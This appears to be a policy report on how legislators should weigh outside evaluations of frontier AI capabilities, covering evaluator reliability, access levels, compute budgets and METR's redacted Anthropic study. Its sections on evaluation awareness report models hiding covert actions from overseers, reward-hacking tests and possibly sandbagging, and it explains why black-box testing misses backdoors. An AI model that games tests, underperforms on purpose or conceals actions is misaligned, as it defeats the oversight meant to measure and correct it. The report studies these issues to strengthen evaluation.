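Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a simple model of this doubt. They imagine an instrument that is either fully reliable, so that it always reports the outcome of the test correctly, or no better than a randomiser, which gives a positive reading with some fixed chance whatever the outcome. The scientist does not know which kind she has. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the evaluator's report is unconnected to the facts, and that an unconnected report would be positive half the time. The rates she should use are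 then

h = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58

f = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

The hit rate has hardly changed, but the false-report rate has almost tripled. A positive report now multiplies her odds by about 4 instead of 12, so her belief reaches 81% instead of 92%. After a null report, her belief is 33% instead of 30%. This kind of doubt mostly reduces how much a positive report should change her belief, whereas weak tests mostly affect null reports.

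It also matters which way an unconnected report would lean. Suppose the evaluator sells protection against AI hacking, and the legislator thinks that any report it made up would be positive. A positive report then raises her belief only to 74%. A null report still has its full effect and leaves her belief at 30%, because this evaluator would publish one only if its tests had led to it. An evaluator's interests can skew its reports in more complicated ways, but a reader can usually take a report more seriously when it goes against those interests.

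Under Bayes' rule, the report also changes her opinion of the evaluator. Suppose she had thought there was only a 1% chance that the model could find such flaws, and that an unconnected report would again be positive half the time. After a positive report, her belief in the ability rises to 4%, while her belief that the report is connected to the facts falls from 80% to 31%. It is sensible for her to trust a source less for making a sensational claim if she has good grounds for the 1%. But if she chose that figure because the idea sounded like science fiction, she will dismiss a competent warning and think less of the people who gave it.

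### A second evaluator

Suppose a second evaluator, with the same rates as the first, also finds nothing. If the two are independent, and the legislator has no doubt that their reports are connected to the facts, she can multiply her odds by 0.42 again, which lowers her probability from 30% to about 15%. A third independent null result would lower it to 7%. If the second evaluator was bound to repeat whatever the first published, its report adds nothing and she should stay at 30%.

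Here, two evaluators are independent if, once we know whether the model has the ability, one evaluator's report makes the other's no more or less likely. Good independent evaluators will still often agree, because each is usually right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

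Goldman uses Bayes' rule to explain why numbers alone don't count. He imagines a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. Call the first source A and the second B. When B agrees with A, the listener should multiply her odds by the weight of A's word and then by

(chance that B agrees with A if the claim is true) / (chance that B agrees with A if the claim is false)

A blind follower always agrees, whether the evaluator is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1, and a thousand followers add no more evidence than one. The fraction would also be 1 for a newsletter that passes on only 40% of an evaluator's findings, if it is as likely to pass on a mistaken finding as a correct one. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

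One opinion can add nothing to another even when neither person copied the other. Barnett describes a woman who tells a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people tell it by the chicken's strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. She judges a particular chicken female, and the millions judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should be undecided, because people using the same method would predictably all give the same answer. On his account, one opinion adds nothing to another when a person who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

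AI evaluators share methods and conditions, so a reader who counts agreeing reports can be misled, even when the reports come from separate organisations that have never discussed their work. If five groups run the same public tasks through the same scaffold, they will all miss an ability that the scaffold cannot draw out, and their five null reports may be worth little more than one. The same is true if the developer gave all five groups the same restricted version of the model.

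Counting evaluators also fails when they disagree. Suppose one evaluator in the example reports the ability and two others find nothing, with all three working independently. The legislator should then be about 68% confident that the model has the ability. A third null result would bring her back to roughly even odds. Goldman likewise concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other.

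### What a dependent evaluator can still add

Most real cases fall between full independence and blind repetition. If the second evaluator copies a null report half the time and runs its own tests the other half, its agreement lowers the legislator's belief from 30% to 23%.

A reviewer can do better than that without running any tests. Suppose the second evaluator only reads the first one's logs, but would notice half of the cases in which the first had missed a real ability, and would never overturn a correct finding that the ability was absent. If it agrees that the model lacks the ability, the legislator's probability that the model has it should fall from 30% to 17%, almost as far as a full independent test would take her. Goldman allows for this, since a critic who checks an argument for flaws is more likely to endorse it if the conclusion is true. The kind of review OpenAI requested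 when it asked outside assessors to examine its methods for testing gpt-oss can therefore be very informative. But Barnett notes that a checker who never changes an answer adds nothing, however long the checking takes, so the legislator would want to know whether the reviewers have ever asked for a correction.

Bovens and Hartmann compare a repeated reading from one instrument with a reading from a different one. The same comparison can be made for the positive report that left the legislator 81% sure, with a 0.2 chance that it was unconnected to the facts. If the same evaluator reads the same test result again and gets the same answer, she should be 85% sure. If a second evaluator, about whom she has the same doubt, reads that result and agrees, she should be 91% sure. If the second evaluator instead runs a separate test with the same rates and also gets a positive result, she should be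 94% sure.

They also found that a reading from a second instrument is not always better than a repeat reading from the first. In one of their examples, each instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives random readings that are rarely positive. Two positive readings from the same instrument raise belief in the hypothesis to 80%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. The repeat reading helps because an unreliable instrument would probably not give a rare reading twice. By their formula, a second instrument is always better if each is more likely than not to be reliable. Their model also favours repetition more than a real evaluator would, because its unreliable instruments draw a fresh random answer every time, whereas a fault in scoring software produces the same wrong answer each time.

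Some philosophers go further and hold that even a completely dependent opinion can count as evidence. David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady) rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2007). Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, explains the argument with climate science. If most climate scientists had simply accepted the findings of a few colleagues, their agreement would still be evidence that those colleagues are reliable, because they would have chosen whom to believe and are good judges of who knows the subject. Alexandra finds this persuasive. Lackey makes a similar point about people who assess a source before relying on it and watch for signs that it is wrong.

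Barnett replies that the assessment provides the evidence here, and the agreement adds nothing to it. He imagines a student, Chad, who decides that his classmate Beth is good at logic and plans to copy her answers in an exam. Anyone who learns what Chad thinks of Beth has some reason to trust her answers. That reason is just as good if Chad falls ill, misses the exam and never copies them.

Coady and Lackey are right that endorsements can be evidence, but the worked example shows how limited this evidence is. Suppose a government institute examines the evaluator's record, finds it excellent and repeats the evaluator's claim without running any tests. At best, this removes the legislator's doubt about whether the report depends on the facts. Her belief after a positive report then rises from 81% to 92%, and further endorsements cannot raise it higher because they do not improve the original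 test. After a null report, the endorsement lowers her belief only from 33% to 30%. A second evaluator that ran its own tests and found nothing would lower it from 33% to 19%, even if she had the same doubts about it as about the first. She should therefore be reassured very little when many respected bodies accept a negative claim, unless some of them tested for the ability themselves.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which each person adopts the judgement of those before them, so a large consensus can rest on two or three early judgements. Capability claims seem prone to this because many organisations write about closed models that few can test.

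### Where the numbers come from

A reader hardly ever knows h or f, which weakens all this arithmetic. To measure an evaluator's hit rate directly, someone would have to take a set of models known to have an ability and count how often the evaluator found it. But for most dangerous abilities, testing is the best available way to find out whether a model has them. Later events reveal some misses, but rarely conclusively, because the model has often changed since the test, as Mythos Preview had by the time it solved Cooling Tower.

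An evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far its reports should change a reader's belief. If only one model in ten has a certain ability, an evaluator that never reports the ability will be right 90% of the time. But its hit rate, the share of models with the ability that it correctly identifies, is zero, and its reports that a model lacks the ability give the reader no information. An evaluator's hit rate may also differ between subjects, because a team expert at breaking into networks may not know how to draw out a model's abilities in virology.

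Real reports also give answers more qualified than yes or no. METR's finding that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to do the work is weaker than a finding that it was unable, and the reader has to guess how often METR would have written "likely unable" if the model had been able to do it.

The legislator can still use rough guesses if she works with ranges. If she starts at even odds, keeps f at 0.05 and puts the hit rate between 0.3 and 0.9, a null report lowers her belief to somewhere between 42% and 10%. If she thinks even 10% is too great a risk to her country's hospitals, she doesn't need to narrow the range. If instead she is sure that the hit rate is 0.6 but unsure whether f is 0.01 or 0.2, a positive report raises her belief to somewhere between 75% and 98%.

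She can also use the ranges to decide what to find out next. For a negative claim, she needs a better estimate of the hit rate, which depends on what the developer let the evaluator do with the model and how hard the evaluator tried. For a positive claim, she needs a better estimate of the false-report rate, which she can get by looking at how the staff checked apparent successes, who gains from the claim, and whether the evaluator's earlier findings held up.

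## What an evaluator with limited access can and cannot find out

How often an evaluator detects a capability that a model has depends partly on the evaluator's skill and partly on the access the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model itself, information about it, and time. An evaluator may have plenty of one and very little of another, and the conclusions it can't reach depend on which it lacks.

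### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the public product, as any customer could. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too few runs for reliable statistics. If the evaluator finds a dangerous ability, people can already use it.

Outside evaluators more often get black-box access before release, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot look inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. It also points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in use, and carry less risk for the developer than deeper access.

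Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had already argued that this is not enough. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible requests, their habits affect which ones they try, and they may misjudge why the model answered as it did. If a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted to appear only after a certain phrase, testers who never type that phrase will see an ordinary model, however many other requests they send. Queries can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. The two papers are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other says it is too low for a rigorous audit.

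Testing a version of the model without safeguards matters because a refusal can get the same score as a failure to do the task. A refusal may come from the model's safety training, a separate filter, or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). An evaluator that cannot switch these off can report what the product does, but not what the underlying model can do.

An evaluator who can read the model's written reasoning can see whether the model got a bad score because it tried and got stuck, misread the task, or decided not to help. They can also see whether a good score came from a shortcut. Without the reasoning, they have to guess from the final answers.

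Grey-box access lets an evaluator see part of the model's workings. It often includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of answering a dangerous question correctly. An evaluator that asks 20 times has a 54% chance of getting no correct answer, while one that can read the probabilities will see the 3% directly. This works best for short answers, because in a longer task, such as a hacking task with thousands of steps, no single probability corresponds to success.

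Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. It also shows what customers could do if the developer sells fine-tuning, or what a thief could do with stolen weights. An evaluator who can't fine-tune the model can say little about either. Fine-tuning results need careful interpretation, because enough extra training can give a model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had.

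White-box access covers all of a model's internals, including its activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network while it works. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing without this access to doing biology without a microscope. They describe tools that pick out concepts in the activations, and others that change the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. An evaluator could use such tools to look for an ability the model has but does not show. But the evidence that this works comes from models anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

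Information about training changes what a test result means. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a failure on virology questions is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the test questions themselves were in the training data, a correct answer may only show that the model memorized it. Evaluators can also learn from the developer's own test results, but sometimes they get only an assurance about those results and have to rely on the developer's word. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

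Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. They tend to use prompts and benchmarks they already have. The AI Security Institute similarly reported in *Early lessons* that it could run automated tests within a few days, but had low confidence that these would show the most advanced abilities. Its most thorough tests, in which human experts carried out full attacks, could take several weeks.

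Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has the complete training data but can only query the model would still struggle to find a backdoor, and one who has access to everything for three days would not have time to use that access.

### What the EU means by "appropriate" access

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not specify what that involves, except that a developer's methods may be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level for each of these standards.

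| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries, the model's reasoning, a version without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | State of the art | AL1 plus fine-tuning and log-probabilities | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
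| AL3 | More innovative | AL2 plus full access to internals | AL2 plus the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Many evaluators get less access than even AL1 provides. AL1 takes its minimum of 20 business days from the Code, which treats that as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the AL1 minimum. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic for its study of AI research were a rare exception.

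Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 access now, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remain. They admit that the Code can be read in other ways, and that they could classify only the access that companies and evaluators had made public. The levels are still useful to the legislator because she can compare them with a report's methods section. If an evaluator had AL1 access for a week and found no sign of a capability, she should not conclude that the model would still lack it after fine-tuning.

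### One success and many failures

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that one genuine success is enough to prove an ability, so evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. To find the most a model can do, they may learn more from closely watching a few long attempts.

If a model fails a task in testing, that does not prove it can't do the task, partly because of chance. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5% of its attempts. An evaluator that makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who makes a hundred has a 99% chance of getting in at least once. The evaluator could address this by testing more, since about 60 failures in a row would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%.

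More attempts will not help if something in the setup stops the model from succeeding. If the model needs 30 million tokens to finish a task and the evaluator cuts it off at 10 million, it will fail every time. Those failures would be strong evidence only about what the model can do with 10 million tokens. This happened with The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

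AISI and Irregular measured how larger budgets affected models' performance on their private hacking tasks. They ran models released up to November 2025 for much longer than usual, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, and gave them ways to keep track of their earlier work. Older models gained relatively little from the extra budget, but newer ones kept improving. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

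At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. But each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens gained roughly as much as going from 5 to 10 million. Each further improvement therefore costs more, especially for an evaluator that runs many tasks several times. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two cyber ranges, found that performance was still rising at the largest budget.

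Gains are smaller in other subjects. AISI found that software engineering scores rose by about 25% when it raised the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. A small budget is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a report that found no hacking ability than a similar report about medical advice.

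*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested letting models submit more than one answer, as well as giving them larger inference budgets. Resubmitting improved results on most benchmarks, and in some runs the model learned only whether its last answer was right. Real users often get that much feedback, as when a hacker tries a password and sees whether it works.

Some changes of setup make little difference. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 289 and 270 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and 122 and 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both differences are well within the margins of error. However, two older models scored significantly higher under the old system. A reader can't tell in advance which changes will matter, so it helps when an evaluator has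 tried several setups.

### What OpenAI asks evaluators to report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks outside evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing, because a setup that suits one claim may be wrong for another. To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same tasks, budget and harness (OpenAI's word for the scaffold and prompts). To find out what one model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. To test safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest realistic attack.

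A score can be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. METR uses a small set of standard scaffolds, which makes its time horizons useful for comparing models, but those scaffolds may lack something that would have helped a particular model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that a capability claim reported without its elicitation setup is really a claim about a testing configuration.

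OpenAI also advises evaluators to call a result a lower bound if the score was still rising when the budget ran out. In its example, AISI's cyber range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving. When a user can try repeatedly, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. At $10 a run, a 5% success rate means about $200 per success, which sounds more worrying than 5% and is probably more useful to a legislator.

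Positive results need checking too. METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes were reward hacks, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Establishing that even one success is genuine can therefore take a lot of work. OpenAI lists other faults to look for, including refusals, unsolvable tasks, and answers the model had already seen.

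The advice is good, and most of it would make outside reports more informative. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidelines on getting the best from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding tool. This probably helps evaluators find more of what the models can do, since OpenAI knows its models well. But an evaluator that relied only on this guidance would tend to miss whatever OpenAI had missed, so its agreement with OpenAI's tests would be weaker evidence that those tests were right.

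### METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. By that estimate, the model should succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours.

METR wrote "at least" because its tasks had become too easy to measure longer horizons reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs both shorter tasks and longer ones that the model often fails. METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

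METR's formula from earlier in this report shows how much the missing longer tasks matter. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is 16 hours if b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is 2, but 32 hours if b is 1. An evaluator with few longer tasks cannot tell from the results which value is right.

Readers can also easily mistake "at least 16 hours" for a guaranteed minimum. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so METR's results were compatible with a horizon about half the headline figure. Readers can conclude that Mythos Preview was very capable at software tasks, but not that it was twice as capable as a model with an eight-hour horizon.

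AISI ran into the same limit with its narrower hacking tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could not tell how quickly their success rate would drop on longer tasks, so the upper ends of its estimates were very uncertain.

Barry, commenting on an online forum, points out that METR's March estimate and AISI's first results both came from an early version that seems notably less capable than the model Anthropic released on 7 April. A reader who applies METR's estimate to the released model may therefore underestimate its capabilities, even if METR made no mistakes.

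A model's time horizon for software also does not reliably carry over to other work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR has argued that its long-run trend holds even if individual estimates are far off. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, a tenfold error shifts any forecast by less than two years. This argument works if the error is about the same for every model. AISI's results suggest that on hacking tasks the error differs between models, because newer ones gain more from larger token budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with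 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For the most advanced models, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five) from roughly 2 hours to 14. METR checks whether its models had enough tokens, so this problem may affect its trend less.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. A model may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. It may also behave well because it has detected the test, in which case the evaluator learns less about how it will behave with customers.

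Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and watched for covert actions, meaning actions the model hid from the people in charge. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in another experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run either experiment, because that access does not allow changes to the model's reasoning.

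Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of test awareness 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs, which it detected from the activations, 6.5% of the time. Apollo therefore asks for access to activations as well as raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Anthropic has suppressed signs of test awareness inside its models to see how they then behave, and in Apollo's view outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

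Parity is a reasonable request, since the developer has already found the access useful. But Apollo overstates the problem when it says that evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Anthropic measured rates of test awareness far below 100% in Mythos Preview. Most of Apollo's evidence also concerns how models tend to behave. Capability claims depend more on whether models hide what they can do, and the evidence for that is weaker.

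In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, although 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. It seems to have noticed the test and done its best anyway. A more capable model might deliberately do worse, and an evaluator that saw only the answers would have trouble distinguishing this from a lack of ability.

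### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to limit what outsiders can see. A competitor or a foreign state could use a stolen model immediately, and could use knowledge of its training methods to build another. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it for a cyberattack. Staff who test models for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another. Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

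In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a matrix that sets kinds of access against kinds of risk. It appears in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts as well as published research and known incidents. Google supported the project. Some of the ratings are below, and a dash means the paper gave none.

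| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. They judge the ability to change a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and test results the least risky, though no kind is free of risk. Queries get a "medium" for theft because even someone who can only send queries could collect enough answers to train an imitation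 of the model.

The matrix is a weaker argument against white-box evaluation than it first appears. It puts reading the weights and reading the activations in the same row, and the "high" for theft comes mainly from the danger that someone copies the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But an evaluator can study activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some risk remains, because even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design.

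Hurel and colleagues propose controls for these risks, such as secure environments that no data can leave, logs of every session, background checks, and passwords that expire when the evaluation ends. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, many of them routine in other industries, could probably make deeper access safe enough. They may be too hopeful about the most sensitive kinds of access, since nobody has yet tried full white-box access to a closed model. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's offices, but in 2025 they considered that unfeasible.

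Security is a much weaker reason for refusing an evaluator another two weeks or a larger token budget. An evaluator that already has the model learns few new secrets by running it for longer. The extra testing mainly uses computing power and staff time, and may delay the release, and a developer may reasonably decide that this is too much. The legislator can accept that decision and still give little weight to the evaluator's report that it did not find the ability, because a good reason for withholding access does not make the tests more likely to find it.

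## What evaluators may publish, and what a redaction tells the reader

An evaluator with good access learns things the developer does not want competitors to know. Developers that give such access often keep the right to redact information from the evaluator's report before publication. The legislator then reads conclusions that rest partly on evidence she cannot see, and she has to decide how much this weakens them.

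She would have faced this problem in November 2026, when METR published its study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speedup matters to governments because, if models do more and more of the work of building their successors, new models may arrive faster than anyone can write rules for them.

### How METR measured the speed-up

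Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI, and the computing power used to train models. They did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR never asked to, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR was therefore judging Anthropic's own records, with help from Anthropic's researchers.

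The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before then)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's progress in the last year would have taken roughly two years at its earlier pace.

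That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about the spread of task difficulty. Other choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

The estimated speed-up is a ratio of two rates, so the earlier period matters as much as the recent one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19. If Anthropic was having a slow spell before October 2025 and its normal rate was 13, the speed-up is about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR found some reason to worry about this, because the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. The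 other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading figure.

METR could publish some evidence that outsiders did not have, including scores for models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these scores make a lasting change in the rate of improvement more likely. From the public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate.

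Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They also guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

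### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

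Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The legislator loses more evidence for some of METR's claims than for others. For the claim that progress has roughly doubled, she still has the index, its interval and the results of the alternative analyses. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is only slightly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 it got by varying the analysis. The two ranges don't mean quite the same thing, but a careful reader of the public evidence would probably have reached a view close to METR's, though with more doubt about whether progress had sped up at all.

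She has much less evidence for the claim that AI caused 80% of it. Benchmark scores show how fast models improve, and they would look the same if the cause were a hundred new engineers. To estimate AI's share, METR had to work out what AI was doing at each stage of building a model and how fast the work would have gone without it. The published version has no figures for individual stages, but it keeps an informal Slack poll in which staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A reader who took it as a sample of the redacted material would be badly misled, because being quicker at one's own tasks does not make a training run finish sooner.

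The redactions matter most for a claim about the future. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions is that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The weight this negative finding deserves depends on how likely METR was to find a bottleneck if there was one, and the legislator cannot estimate that without knowing which bottlenecks METR looked for and how.

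Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right. By his account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so whatever they saw was enough to change their minds. But the redacted evidence could be the most informative available and still be hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure what to make of it.

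That ambiguity means the legislator loses more from the redactions. When experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence, having only METR's summary keeps her from hearing those who would have disagreed with it. She would lose little if a hidden log showed beyond doubt that a model had broken into a network, since any competent reader would have summarised it the same way.

### The August risk report in two versions

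On the same day, METR published a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models, and it had also given METR a private version of the August report.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR did its own calculation with the private figures, and one leading indicator showed a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

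Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not suspect that the company thought it might already have passed 2. This doubt was relevant to Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

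The public version of the August report had no black bar to mark the omission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* called the report moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He could not check that presumption, but METR partly could, because it had both versions. In this section METR found a misleading emphasis, which is much better than a concealed serious problem. But by then the public wording had been in circulation for almost twelve weeks. On 14 August, for instance, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

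The August and November figures are also easy to confuse. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. For its headline figure in November, METR compared the models' rate of improvement with the rate in an earlier period. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be multiplying the rate of progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. This rough calculation ignores the help AI already gave in the earlier period, but it shows that "about twice as fast" and "not yet by a factor of 2" can both be true.

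### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

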